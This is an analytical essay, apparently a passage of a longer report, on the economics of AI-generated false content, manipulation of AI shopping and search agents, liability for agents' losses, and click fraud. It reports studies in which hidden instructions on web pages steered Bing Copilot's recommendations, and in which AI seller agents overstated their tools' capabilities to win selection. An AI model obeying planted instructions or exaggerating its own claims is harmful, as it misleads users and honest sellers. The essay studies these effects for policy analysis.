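Here *K* is the amount of AI, *L* is the amount of labour and *A* is the producer's productivity. The weight *δ* reflects how much AI contributes to production. The exponent *g* determines how easily AI can replace labour, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − *g*). As AI gets cheaper, its share of producers' costs grows if σ is above 1, because they readily switch to it, and shrinks if σ is below 1, because they still need people. Zhang and Zhang assume that σ is above 1 for low-quality content and below 1 for high-quality content.

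The participants then move in three stages:

1. The platform decides how strictly to moderate and how prominently to show each kind of content. It earns a share of the advertising revenue from whatever it shows, minus the cost of moderation.
2. Producers decide what to make. For each unit, they earn their share of the advertising revenue minus the cost of production.
3. Readers see an unreliable sign of each item's quality, and each decides whether to pay a personal checking cost to learn the truth.

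Low-quality content makes the signs less reliable for everyone, and checking makes them more reliable.

Zhang and Zhang identify three market failures. Producers ignore the harm that false content does to readers and to public trust. If the platform profits from attention to bad content, it moderates too little of it and promotes too much. Readers check too little because nobody pays them for improving the signs that others rely on, which is the free riding Varian describes. The paper proposes a separate remedy for each failure: a tax on low-quality content, rules on labelling where content comes from, and legal duties for platforms.

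### Does cheaper AI favour bad content?

The main claim is that when AI gets cheaper, the cost of low-quality content falls by a larger percentage than the cost of high-quality content. For a small price change, the percentage change in cost is proportional to AI's share of that cost. If AI's share stays at 80% for low-quality content and 20% for high-quality content, halving the price of AI cuts the cost of low-quality content by about 43% (0.5^0.8 ≈ 0.57) and the cost of high-quality content by about 13% (0.5^0.2 ≈ 0.87).

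But the assumption about substitution is not enough to establish which share is larger. With *r* as the price of AI and *w* as the wage, the model gives

AI's share of cost / labour's share of cost = (*δ* / (1 − *δ*))^σ × (*w* / *r*)^(σ − 1)

The result therefore also depends on the weight *δ*. Zhang and Zhang prove that the low-quality share rises and the high-quality share falls as AI gets cheaper, but not that the low-quality share is already larger.

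In their simulation, AI makes up a larger share of the cost of low-quality content than of high-quality content, because they chose to give it a weight of 0.65 in the first and 0.35 in the second. With their AI price of 1 and wage of 8, AI accounts for 88% of the cost of low-quality content and 27% of the cost of high-quality content. Halving the price of AI then cuts the two costs by 46% and 16%.

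If the two weights are swapped, the shares are almost equal, at 53% and 49%, and the claim holds only while the price of AI is below about 0.16 of the wage. The simulations use AI prices from 0.6 to 1.4, and with swapped weights the highest of these would reverse the result. Such weights are plausible, because AI may do most of the work on a good translation that a person then corrects, while a convincing fake testimonial may need a person with an established account.

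The claim is therefore true for any weights once AI is cheap enough. AI is certainly cheap next to human work, but it is hard to say whether it is cheap enough, because the model's unit of AI has no obvious real-world size.

The model also leaves out the cost of placing planted content, which is a more serious problem. Generating the Chinese vendor's posts in the Fudan experiment would have cost about 0.5% of what the vendor charged, so halving the price of AI again would lower the vendor's charge by only about 0.25%. Attackers made their large saving when AI replaced human writers, and further price cuts will matter much less to those who pay for accounts and placement.

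### Does cheaper AI leave people worse off?

Zhang and Zhang go further and argue that cheaper AI reduces overall welfare, which they call the paradox of AI progress. Their simulations support one part of this argument, that cheaper AI increases pollution, meaning the share of readers' attention that goes to low-quality content. Pollution was 0.568 when AI cost 1.4 and 0.954 when AI cost 0.6, and its correlation with the price of AI was −0.77.

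The evidence on welfare is much weaker. The correlation between the price of AI and welfare was only +0.167 across 20 combinations of settings, which could easily be chance. The proof is also incomplete, because it derives a loss of welfare from the rise in pollution alone and leaves out the savings from cheaper production. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) includes both effects in a different model and finds that cheaper AI lowers total welfare only if pollution does enough harm. The paradox is therefore possible, but whether it occurs depends on the size of that harm, which nobody has yet measured.

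### When checking gets cheaper too

In the model, AI lowers the cost of writing but not readers' cost of checking. In reality both have fallen, and checking one claim against the web now costs about a cent.

In one simulation, Zhang and Zhang lowered the maximum checking cost and left the price of AI alone. Pollution fell from 0.774 to 0.612 and welfare rose by 1.6%, which gives a rough idea of how much checking costs matter. Their tests of cheaper AI left checking costs unchanged, so those tests cannot show which effect would be larger if both fell together.

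The worked example suggests that readers would check more if AI became cheaper. If cheaper AI doubled the chance of a successful attack and halved the cost of checking, a check would cost 10 cents instead of 20 and save the reader 30 cents instead of 15. Every reader would then pay for the check, though they would still ignore its benefit to others. Attackers could respond by moving to claims that remain expensive to check.

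Checking could also become harder as false content spreads. In Zhang and Zhang's model in *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), checking takes more time and works less reliably when AI-generated content is more common or contains more errors. People also gain more from checking when their neighbours check, whereas in Varian's model one person's effort replaces another's. A group whose members gain in this way could settle into a habit of checking or of not checking. Zhang and Zhang claim in their abstract that the model has only one possible outcome, but they prove only that at least one exists, which does not rule out a group getting stuck in the habit of not checking.

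Agents may also fail to benefit from information they can verify. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested markets in which AI experts sell services to AI customers who know less than they do. One rule made the service verifiable, which prevented overcharging, but it brought little benefit, partly because customers did not use prices to work out which experts had a reason to be honest. When experts had reputations, customers entered the market immediately.

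### The honest seller's dilemma

If readers check too little, honest sellers may feel they have to manipulate agents as well. Many already practise generative engine optimization, writing content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested a manipulative version of this. They created web pages for fictitious cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these and real cameras from brands such as Nikon. Hidden instructions raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real ones.

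The researchers then had four listings compete on Bing and Perplexity and varied how many of them manipulated the search engine. A seller always gained by manipulating it, however many rivals already did. But when all four did, the search engine recommended each of them less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks.

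This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. In an invented example, 100 people ask an agent to recommend one of two sellers. The table shows how many customers one seller gets.

| | Rival stays honest | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stays honest | 50 | 20 |
| Seller manipulates | 70 | 35 |

Each seller gets more customers by manipulating, whatever its rival does. But if both manipulate, each gets 35 customers instead of the 50 it would get if neither did, and the remaining 30 people get no recommendation.

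Sellers who meet repeatedly might still refrain from manipulating. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models the dilemma as a game repeated forever. Suppose that, in the invented example, any manipulation leads both sellers to manipulate from then on. Staying honest is then worthwhile if a customer next month is worth at least (70 − 50) / (70 − 35) = 57% as much as a customer now. But sellers must notice who cheated, which is difficult on a forum where anyone can open a new account.

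Hu also finds that capping the success rate of attacks barely reduces the incentive to manipulate. The table suggests one reason. If manipulation were half as effective, a lone manipulator would get 60 customers, its honest rival 35, and each of two manipulators 42.5. Manipulating would still be the better choice whether or not the rival did it, and the 57% threshold would not change. A weaker attack is not worthwhile only when the extra customers don't cover its cost, which AI has made very low.

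### Honest rewriting and competition

The dilemma in Nestaas and colleagues' tests depended mainly on hidden instructions, which the best recent models usually ignore. Honest rewriting rarely helped a page in *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine methods, such as simplifying the language or adding quotations, in each of six areas. Only three of the 54 combinations moved the page significantly higher in GPT-4o-mini's answers, and none in Claude 3.5 Haiku's. For retail products, the best method moved a page up 0.36 places on average, while putting the page first in the material the model read moved it up 2.77.

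Even those gains shrank towards zero as more sellers used the same method, because one page can move up only if another moves down. If everyone rewrites honestly, sellers lose little more than the cost of rewriting. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews end-to-end tests in which rewriting the main text of pages even reduced final citations by about 6%, because search systems retrieved the new versions less often.

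More elaborate methods put more pressure on rivals. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-120b five pages per question, so an equal share of visibility is 20. A page that had not been rewritten scored 20.03 when none of its rivals had been either, and averaged 17.99 across tests in which zero to four rivals had been rewritten. When all four rivals had been rewritten, a page that used a single standard technique scored below 20, so its owner would have done better if nobody had rewritten anything. The result shows why sellers feel pressure to join in, but not that they all lose, because visibility here is a share of a fixed total and other pages gained what this one lost.

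Competition for visibility may also make pages less accurate. Sourirajan and colleagues' method raised a page's score to 32.62, but a language-model judge's rating of its faithfulness fell from 8.29 to 4.90, even though the rewriting instructions banned invented facts and sources. The rating measured departures from the original page, so some of the additions may have been true.

### Sellers and buyers that are both agents

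*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the most informative test on 2026 systems, combines the lemons problem and the sellers' dilemma. The researchers built markets from real tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram, with ten tools for each platform. An AI agent wrote each tool's description and could revise it in each of 19 rounds, instructed only to get its tool selected more often. Buyer agents running Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol then chose a tool for each of 360 questions, using only the descriptions. The researchers had run every tool in advance, so they knew which ones could answer.

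All five seller models began to overstate what their tools delivered. On Amazon, the original descriptions listed an average of 0.4 kinds of data that the tool usually failed to return. The average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tool that could answer the most questions often lost customers.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share of choices, Amazon | Best tool's share of choices, Instagram |
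|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

Under the first four models, buyers did about as well as before because they moved to other capable tools. Under Gemini, the sellers copied one another until their descriptions were nearly alike, and buyers mostly picked whichever tool came first in the list. Buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, close to the 28% they would have got by choosing at random, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. At the start, no buyer chose the tools that could answer almost nothing, but buyers later chose them between a quarter and two fifths of the time.

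This is closer to Akerlof's market for lemons than to the prisoner's dilemma. Every buyer had to choose a tool, so sellers as a group lost no customers. Buyers and the sellers of good tools lost, while the sellers of bad tools gained. Sellers would lose as a group only if disappointed buyers left, or if agents refused to recommend anything, as Claude 3 Opus did. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated a market in which sellers and a platform exploited the biases of AI shoppers. Sellers' profits fell by 21.5% and consumers lost 37.1%, while the platform gained. The harm disappeared when the shoppers judged products only on quality and price, but they can do that only if they know the quality.

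Tang and colleagues' market was harsher than a real store in some ways, since buyers saw no vendor names, prices or usage figures and could not try another tool after a failure. The outcome also depended heavily on the sellers' instructions. In a shorter test on Amazon, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools return made Gemini's exaggeration mild. But sellers write those instructions, and exaggerating wins them customers. Tang and colleagues suggest that the store publish its own records of what each tool returns next to the seller's description, which would let one set of records serve every buyer.

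## Who pays when a misled agent causes a loss

A store has little reason to publish such records while someone else pays for its buyers' mistakes. Who bears the loss currently depends more on how the agent paid than on who could have caught the false text.

### Following one fake shop

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a vacuum cleaner for up to $200. The agent reads a planted forum comment and pays the shop the comment recommends. The shop is fake, and nothing arrives.

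If the agent paid by credit card, the user will probably get the money back. American law lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that never arrived, whether a person or a program chose the shop. The bank that issued the card reverses the payment and collects the $200 from the shop's bank, which bears the loss if the fraudster has already emptied the account.

The dispute is harder to settle if the shop is real and the agent bought the wrong thing. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* describes an agent that books the wrong flight but stays within its spending limit. Banks normally ask whether the cardholder authorised the transaction, but here the cardholder authorised the agent and never wanted that flight. Visa requires agent payments to follow the cardholder's instructions and companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days, but neither the instructions nor the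 confirmations show how the agent interpreted the request. According to TinyFish, neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category for agents' mistakes. The payments company Eco says Mastercard's agent programme keeps the ordinary rules, so consumers can still dispute charges.

In April 2026 American Express promised to go further and cover charges that result from an agent's error. Its page *The next generation of commerce* sets two main conditions. The customer must have authorised an agent registered with the company, and the agent must have sent an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. The page describes this as a future protection. The detailed terms will determine whether an agent misled by a planted comment has made an "error".

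A user whose agent paid from a bank account is in a much weaker position. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50. But it excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave account access, unless the customer has told the bank to stop them. An agent with permission to pay probably falls under that exclusion, although the rule's drafters had people in mind. If hidden instructions led the agent to pay, however, a court might decide that the attacker initiated the transfer.

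In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, the cybercrime researcher Tyler Moore describes losing $789.99 to a scam in April 2024. Moore received a fraudulent payment request through PayPal, mistook a text from a spouse for confirmation that it was genuine, and paid. PayPal opened a dispute at 8:46 pm and closed it 18 minutes later because nobody else had used the account. It then advised Moore to contact the seller, who was the scammer. The bank also refused a refund.

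### What the other parties owe

The user could try to recover the $200 from the company that made the agent. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for customers outside Europe limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. For someone paying $20 a month, that is $240, which would cover the vacuum cleaner. But OpenAI also provided the service "as is" and warned users not to treat its output as their only source of facts, so a user would struggle to show that it owed anything.

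The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and doesn't require victims to prove that the maker was careless. However, it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost personal files, not for purely financial losses, so it would not return the $200. As AIhub notes, the EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove.

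Companies that deploy an agent for their own customers are more exposed to liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The case is a weak precedent for losses to the fake shop, because the chatbot spoke for the airline about the airline's own policy, while a shopping agent works for the user and repeats what strangers wrote.

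The forum that hosted the comment and the search service that returned it have the best protection from liability. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally stops courts from treating a website or search engine as the publisher of what other people write. It is less clear whether the law covers answers that an AI system composes itself. In the EU, hosts become liable for illegal content only if they know about it and fail to act.

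Insurance fills few of these gaps. Standard business liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Some companies sell specialist cover, such as Armilla, which offers policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay businesses when an AI system performs worse than expected. These policies protect the business that uses the agent, so the user in the example would benefit only if that business owed the $200.

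Franklin and colleagues call the lack of clear liability rules the "Accountability Gap". In their example, a compromised agent commits a financial crime, and the law does not settle how to divide liability among the agent's operator, the model's provider and the website's owner. Franklin and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish sites that deliberately trap agents from content that an agent merely misunderstands. The planted comment fits neither description, since the forum's owner did not write it and the agent understood it.

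Legal scholars disagree about how much new law this requires. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes the common argument that AI is too unpredictable for courts to establish who caused the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that recent laws increasingly reject an AI system's autonomy as an excuse, but still do not specify how the user and the developer should share the loss. For example, California has barred defendants since January 2026 from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, but a user suing the developer still has to show that the developer did something wrong.

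### The least-cost avoider

One long-standing answer in law and economics is that the least-cost avoider should pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply. Moore stresses that this need not be the party most to blame.

The worked example shows why the choice matters. One check of the 40 pages, shared by all users, saves $1,500 on average. Suppose a company has to bear a share λ of the losses and can make the check once for everybody at a cost *K*. With *d*, *R*, *e*, *s* and *L* as before, the check is worth buying if

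*K* < λ × *d* × *R* × *e* × *s* × *L* = λ × $1,500

The shared check costs 20 cents, so a company that bore only 1% of the losses would buy it. Hourly rechecking for a month costs $144, which would be worth paying if the company bore at least about 10% of the losses. Users bear all the losses today and still don't check, because each would have to pay for a separate check. Making the company liable for a modest share of the losses could therefore achieve more than leaving users to bear them all.

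Moore adds that an intermediary has to be able to see the fraud. A money-transfer firm such as Western Union usually doesn't know what a payment is for, so making it liable may not prevent much. In Moore's case, by contrast, PayPal's own system delivered the fraudulent request. An agent maker is more like PayPal, because it has the user's request, the pages the agent read and the purchase that followed. But it may know nothing about the shop's earlier customers. Card companies have that information, and payment networks can cut off a merchant that draws too many complaints. The cheapest way to prevent losses may therefore involve both the agent maker and a card company, because each has only part of the evidence.

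### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

The classic evidence for this principle comes from disputes over cash machines. In 1980 an American court believed a customer who denied making a withdrawal, although the bank's experts insisted she must have made it. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was cheating. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reports that British banks told people who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had robbed them.

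The American rule encouraged false claims, but these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. The British rule did less obvious harm by making the banks careless. Staff who stole from customers knew the bank would probably dismiss any complaint. Most such thefts happened at machines near the victim's home, which the banks took as a sign that the customer had been careless with the card. The banks also kept no central record of complaints, so they could not tell how much fraud they had.

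The error rate that banks gave for cash machine withdrawals rose once customers took them to court. In June 1992 a British minister stated that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day, or one in 1.5 million. During the litigation this figure rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000 and finally one in 34,000, or 44 times the original rate. Anderson guessed that it was one in 10,000. At that rate, someone who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have about a one in four chance of running into an error.

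Moore reports that Britain had higher fraud losses per head than the United States, even though banks in both countries used similar technology. American banks apparently also spent less on security, but chose measures that worked, such as cameras that could settle a dispute. Customers in Norway and the Netherlands, like those in Britain, had to prove the bank wrong, and both countries went through similar waves of fraud, so the link between this burden of proof and fraud is less likely to be a coincidence.

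The comparison is still only suggestive, because it covers a handful of countries that differed in more than their rules on refunds. British banks turned away so many complaints that nobody could measure their losses properly, and Anderson was advising the customers who were suing them. Liability also didn't make American banks buy everything security engineers recommended. At least 1,000 of them processed their own card transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 processing centres had installed the secure hardware for protecting customers' PINs.

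Moore finds the same pattern in crimes reported to the FBI. In 2023, victims reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries usually pay, such as card fraud. Moore gives a total of $11.5 billion for crimes that victims usually pay for themselves. The categories listed in the paper add up to only $9.7 billion, but that is still 15 times the $628 million. Between 2021 and 2023, the losses that intermediaries usually pay for fell by about 31%, while those that victims usually bear grew by 72% on Moore's totals.

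These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The average investment scam in the 2023 data cost its victim about $115,000, far more than a shopper is likely to lose on a fake vacuum cleaner, whoever is liable. People who got their money back also have less reason to contact the FBI, so the reports probably underrepresent them. A better test would change who pays for one kind of fraud and measure the effect.

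### Britain's refunds for tricked customers

In October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks and other payment firms to refund victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which scammers trick customers into sending them money. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. Firms may deduct up to £100 per claim and can refuse customers who ignored warnings or otherwise took too little care. The regulator had planned to cap refunds at £415,000 but lowered the limit to £85,000 after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The lower cap covers more than 99% of eligible claims.

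In July 2026 the regulator published Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies*, which compares the rule's first year with 2023.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of all scam losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

Total losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. The total that banks refunded hardly changed, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller amount. Banks used to refund £54 of every £100 that customers lost. For every £100 lost before, customers now lose £79 and banks refund about £51 of it, so the amount customers bear has fallen from £46 to roughly £28.

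The banks paid for this mainly through prevention and paperwork, which cost them an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. One firm told Frontier Economics that its chief executive had led a review of its fraud controls and that the refund rule was the main reason for the investment. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. The change was greatest for banks that received stolen money, since few had ever had to pay for scams by their own account holders. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%.

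The rule took effect for every firm at once, so there is no comparison group. Firms with unusually bad figures also tend to improve even if nobody intervenes. But the firms' own accounts of why they invested support the evaluation's conclusion that the rule was a key cause, though probably not the only one.

It is less certain that the rule was worth its cost. Frontier Economics subtracts the banks' extra costs from the £73 million and arrives at a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. But the rule does not cover payments abroad, and losses from scams that used them rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If that whole £39 million increase came from scammers avoiding the new controls, the true reduction would be £34 million, which is less than the banks spent. The rule's effect could also be larger than £73 million, because fraud might have grown without it and because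 victims report some scams only after many months. If losses from those late-reported scams fell as much as the rest, the reduction was £91 million. The evaluation does not estimate how much fraud moved abroad, so the net benefit is plausible but unproven.

The banks object that they are paying for other companies' failures. Their trade association, UK Finance (2026), points out that only banks refund victims, although most scams start online or by phone. Card companies would have the same objection to a rule that made only them pay for losses caused by misled agents, since the false text reaches the agent through a forum and a search service.

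### Do refunds make people careless?

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) found no sign in the first 18 months that people took less care because they expected a refund, the usual worry about such schemes, set out in Grant Thornton's *Balancing risk and trust*. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, and the share fell to 2% in early 2026.

That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Banks told Frontier Economics that they found it hard to reject a claim on those grounds even when they thought the customer had been careless. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and people are unlikely to change their behaviour because of a rule they have never heard of. Carelessness could therefore still grow as more people learn about refunds. However, being scammed is unpleasant even for people who get their money back, and FF News' *International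 Fraud Awareness Week* reports a survey by the regulator in which victims who had received refunds described themselves as more vigilant.

False claims also appear to be rare, as they were at American cash machines. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they concluded the customer had invented the scam, although a few firms suspect that more claims were invented than they can prove.

Someone who delegates shopping to an agent has already stopped inspecting each shop, so the prospect of a refund can't make them much less careful about that. It could affect earlier decisions, such as which agent to use and how much it may spend without asking. A rule for agents could keep the deductible and refuse refunds above a spending limit the user had agreed to. Both would be easier to apply than a test of whether the user had been careful enough.

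### Applying the British rule to agents

The British rule may not cover the fake shop. It protects a consumer who has been deceived into authorising a payment. A user who approved the vacuum cleaner after reading the agent's false recommendation fits that description. But if the agent chose the shop and paid on its own, the fraudster deceived only the agent, and a bank could argue that no consumer was deceived. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult on changes to the scheme before the end of 2026, according to its *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, but its stated aim is to make banks apply the rule more consistently.

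*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes three ways to deal with harm caused by agents. The stick is ordinary liability in court. The carrot is immunity for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits. The net is a fund that compensates victims without anyone having to prove fault.

The British scheme compensates victims and also gives firms a financial reason to prevent losses. Victims don't have to prove that a bank did anything wrong, and the two firms that handled the payment pay for each refund. A fund that charged every firm the same fee would compensate victims just as well, but it would give a careless firm no reason to improve. Under an audit requirement, a company that passed would have no financial reason to look for attacks the auditor had missed.

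For agents, the closest equivalent would be to split the loss between the agent's maker and the bank that took on the fake shop as a customer. Each would bear half of the $3,000 in the worked example, which would be enough to justify any shared check costing less than $750. The bank could also examine the shop before opening its account, which would protect people who shop without agents.

But liability may not persuade companies to share what they know. British payment firms told Frontier Economics that sharing fraud data is valuable only when most firms take part, that it costs small firms relatively more, and that attempts to make it compulsory had stalled. Agent makers would face the same difficulty if each kept its own list of comments planted to mislead agents.

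Liability could also make agents less useful. Stronger fraud controls have added delays and extra questions to some British payments, though the evaluation found little sign of wider harm. An agent maker that had to refund every bad purchase might steer users towards large, established shops. A new shop with an excellent vacuum cleaner would then lose sales because of the precautions as well as the fraud.

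### Losses that no rule reaches

Every rule so far depends on the victim noticing a loss and claiming it. In the worked example, each misled user loses $1, perhaps because the recommended product is slightly worse than the best one. Five minutes spent on a claim is worth more than that at the minimum wage, so nobody would bother even if the refund were certain. The combined loss could be worth pursuing, but only through a regulator or a joint lawsuit.

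Losses from bad advice are even harder to recover. Someone who takes a useless supplement on an agent's recommendation has received what they ordered. The British scheme excludes disputes about the quality of goods, and a card dispute helps little if the seller described the product accurately and the false claim appeared in a forum. If a trading agent buys shares because of a false report, its owner also has nobody to ask for a refund, because the trade went through correctly at the market price.

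Honest sellers lose customers even though they take no part in the transaction. In the tool market that Tang and colleagues simulated, the best Amazon tool lost more than four fifths of its customers once Gemini wrote the descriptions. American law lets a business sue a competitor for false advertising, but the tool's owner would have to discover that agents had stopped recommending it and then prove that a particular false description was the reason. A planted comment is harder to pursue because its author is usually anonymous and, as Franklin and colleagues point out, an agent's output is difficult to trace back to the text that influenced it.

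## Whether search engines and platforms have reason to filter

Search engines, search services and forums decide which content reaches agents, so they can check a page once for everyone who would receive it. Whether they do depends on how much corrupt pages harm them. The same question arose with click fraud in online advertising, because the company best placed to catch the fraud also made money from it.

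### Paid for every fake click

Search engines charge advertisers for each click on an advertisement. Click fraud means clicking without any interest in buying. Websites that display the advertisements for a share of the revenue do it to raise their income, and advertisers do it to use up a rival's budget. Search engines are supposed to filter out fake clicks, but they earn money from every one they miss.

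In 2005 Google's finance chief warned that click fraud could threaten the company's business model. The next year Google paid $90 million to settle a lawsuit over click fraud. Its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, argued that year that advertisers would eventually pay less for bad clicks, so there was "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". The Click Fraud Network, an industry group, estimated that 16.2% of paid clicks on search engines and 28.1% of those on outside websites may have been fraudulent in the third quarter of 2007.

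Wilbur and Zhu, in *Click Fraud* (2009), worked out when each of them would be right. Two advertisers in their model compete for one advertising slot. The higher bidder gets it and pays the other's bid for each click. If the slot brings *n* genuine clicks and *r* fake ones, and the genuine clicks are worth Δ in total to an advertiser, the most that advertiser can afford to bid per click is

bid = Δ / (*n* + *r*)

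Suppose the slot brings 800 genuine clicks a week, each worth $1 to the lower bidder. Without fraud, that advertiser bids $1 and the search engine collects $800 from the winner. If 200 fake clicks bring the total to 1,000, the fraud rate is 20%, the bid falls to $0.80 and the search engine still collects $800. Schmidt's argument holds here, because the advertisers pay no more than they would without fraud. But the search engine would also collect $800 if it removed the fake clicks, so spending money on filtering would not raise its revenue.

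Even in this case, it may have some reason to filter. If the 200 fake clicks came from an outside website that keeps half the revenue from its clicks, $80 of the $800 would go to the fraudster.

The argument fails when advertisers don't know how much fraud to expect. Suppose an advertiser gets no fake clicks in three weeks out of four and 800 in the fourth, so the weekly average is still 200. For this example, the model gives the following results.

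| Fake clicks per week | Competition for the slot | Search engine's average weekly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | $800 |
| 200, known in advance | Any | $800 |
| 0 or 800, unpredictable | Two equally keen advertisers | $600 |
| 0 or 800, unpredictable | One much keener than the other | $875 |

When the two advertisers are equally keen, the winner makes little profit on each click, so it protects itself with a budget that covers only 800 clicks. In a bad week the budget runs out halfway through, and the rival takes over the slot. The model exaggerates the drop to $600 because it has no third bidder, which lets the rival have the slot free for the rest of the week.

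If one advertiser earns, say, $3 from each genuine click, it keeps paying through the bad weeks. For each click it pays the lower bidder's bid, which is now 87.5 cents instead of 80 because the lower bidder would have capped its own budget and avoided the worst of the fraud. The winner pays for an average of 1,000 clicks a week at that price, and the search engine earns $75 more a week than it would without fraud.

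Wilbur and Zhu expect close competition for general search terms and much less for brand names. A search engine that cared only about revenue might therefore police "hotel" thoroughly and a particular hotel chain's name less thoroughly, and advertisers would struggle to tell. The paper is theoretical and offers no evidence that any search engine did this.

The abstract of *Click Fraud* also reports that fraud can raise revenue when the search engine ranks advertisements partly by how often people click on them. This result looks weaker because the working-paper version reuses a formula from the case without fraud, in which every click earns the advertiser a profit, and adds the fake clicks to the genuine ones. The formula therefore implies that two identical advertisers would bid full value for clicks they know to be worthless.

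### When filtering pays

Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*. In their model, better filtering benefits search engines, advertisers and the websites that display the ads, so search engines have a reason to invest in it. Search engines also have a reason not to undercount invalid clicks, because of how others respond.

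The two analyses seem to differ mainly in what they assume about the websites. Wilbur and Zhu treat the number of fake clicks from websites as given when they calculate the search engine's revenue. Asdemir and colleagues make the websites' honesty depend on how the search engine rewards it. In their model, a search engine that lets fake clicks through encourages its partners to produce more of them, and honest partners earn less.

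Wilbur and Zhu analyze the websites' choices in a separate part of their paper, and the results fit this view. A website paid a fixed sum per click has more reason to cheat than one paid a share of the revenue, since fake clicks eventually lower what advertisers bid. But if the same bid applies to thousands of websites, one site's cheating hardly affects it. Wilbur and Zhu therefore suggest letting advertisers bid separately for each website. If a site then doubled its clicks with fakes, its price per click would halve and it would gain nothing.

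Economists have repeatedly studied whether ad networks have reason to fight fraud. *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence*, a recent paper in *Management Science*, cites a 2008 Stanford report titled "Should ad networks bother fighting click fraud? (Yes, they should.)" Economic models of the problem agree on more than their conclusions suggest. A gatekeeper gains from filtering when fraud would otherwise grow and when customers can see the fraud and spend less because of it. It gains little, or even loses, when customers can't leave or can't tell how much fraud they are paying for.

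### Audits and public lists

Search engines could not settle the matter by explaining how they caught fake clicks, because fraudsters could use the explanation to avoid detection. Alexander Tuzhilin, who examined Google's methods for the lawsuit, called this the fundamental problem of click fraud prevention. Wilbur and Zhu doubt that competition would solve it, because a rival search engine could not prove its honesty either, and advertisers who profit from each click tend to buy from every search engine.

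They recommend a neutral auditor that would see the detection methods and keep them secret. Other media already relied on outsiders such as Nielsen, which measured television audiences, and the Audit Bureau of Circulations, which confirmed newspaper sales. These examples suggest that such audits can work commercially, but they don't show how much fraud the audits would prevent. Judging whether a click was genuine is also harder than counting newspapers.

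A simpler measure helped against a related fraud, in which sellers offered advertising space on well-known websites without the right to sell it. Since 2017 publishers have been able to post a public file called ads.txt that lists the companies authorised to sell their space. A buyer can look up a seller in the file before paying, without judging anyone's intentions. The lookup costs almost nothing, and every buyer can use the same file.

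An ads.txt file works only as well as the publisher maintains it. In 2020 Integral Ad Science, a company that sells advertising checks, described a scheme it named 404bot, which sold ad space on invented pages of real websites. The scheme exploited publishers whose files listed many resellers that nobody had checked carefully. Ads.txt also does not stop fake clicks sold through an authorised company. For agents, a similar file could confirm that a shop's product page came from the shop, but it could not show that a comment on an authentic Reddit page was honest.

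### What search services have at stake

Many agents buy their searches from specialised services. Eden AI's *Best Web Search APIs for AI Agents* lists prices of $1 per 1,000 searches at Serper, $2 at Firecrawl and $5 at Brave. These services charge for each search whatever it returns, so they earn nothing extra from a corrupt page, whereas a search engine earns money from a fake click. Their incentives are therefore somewhat better than a search engine's, but they may have too little at stake to filter.

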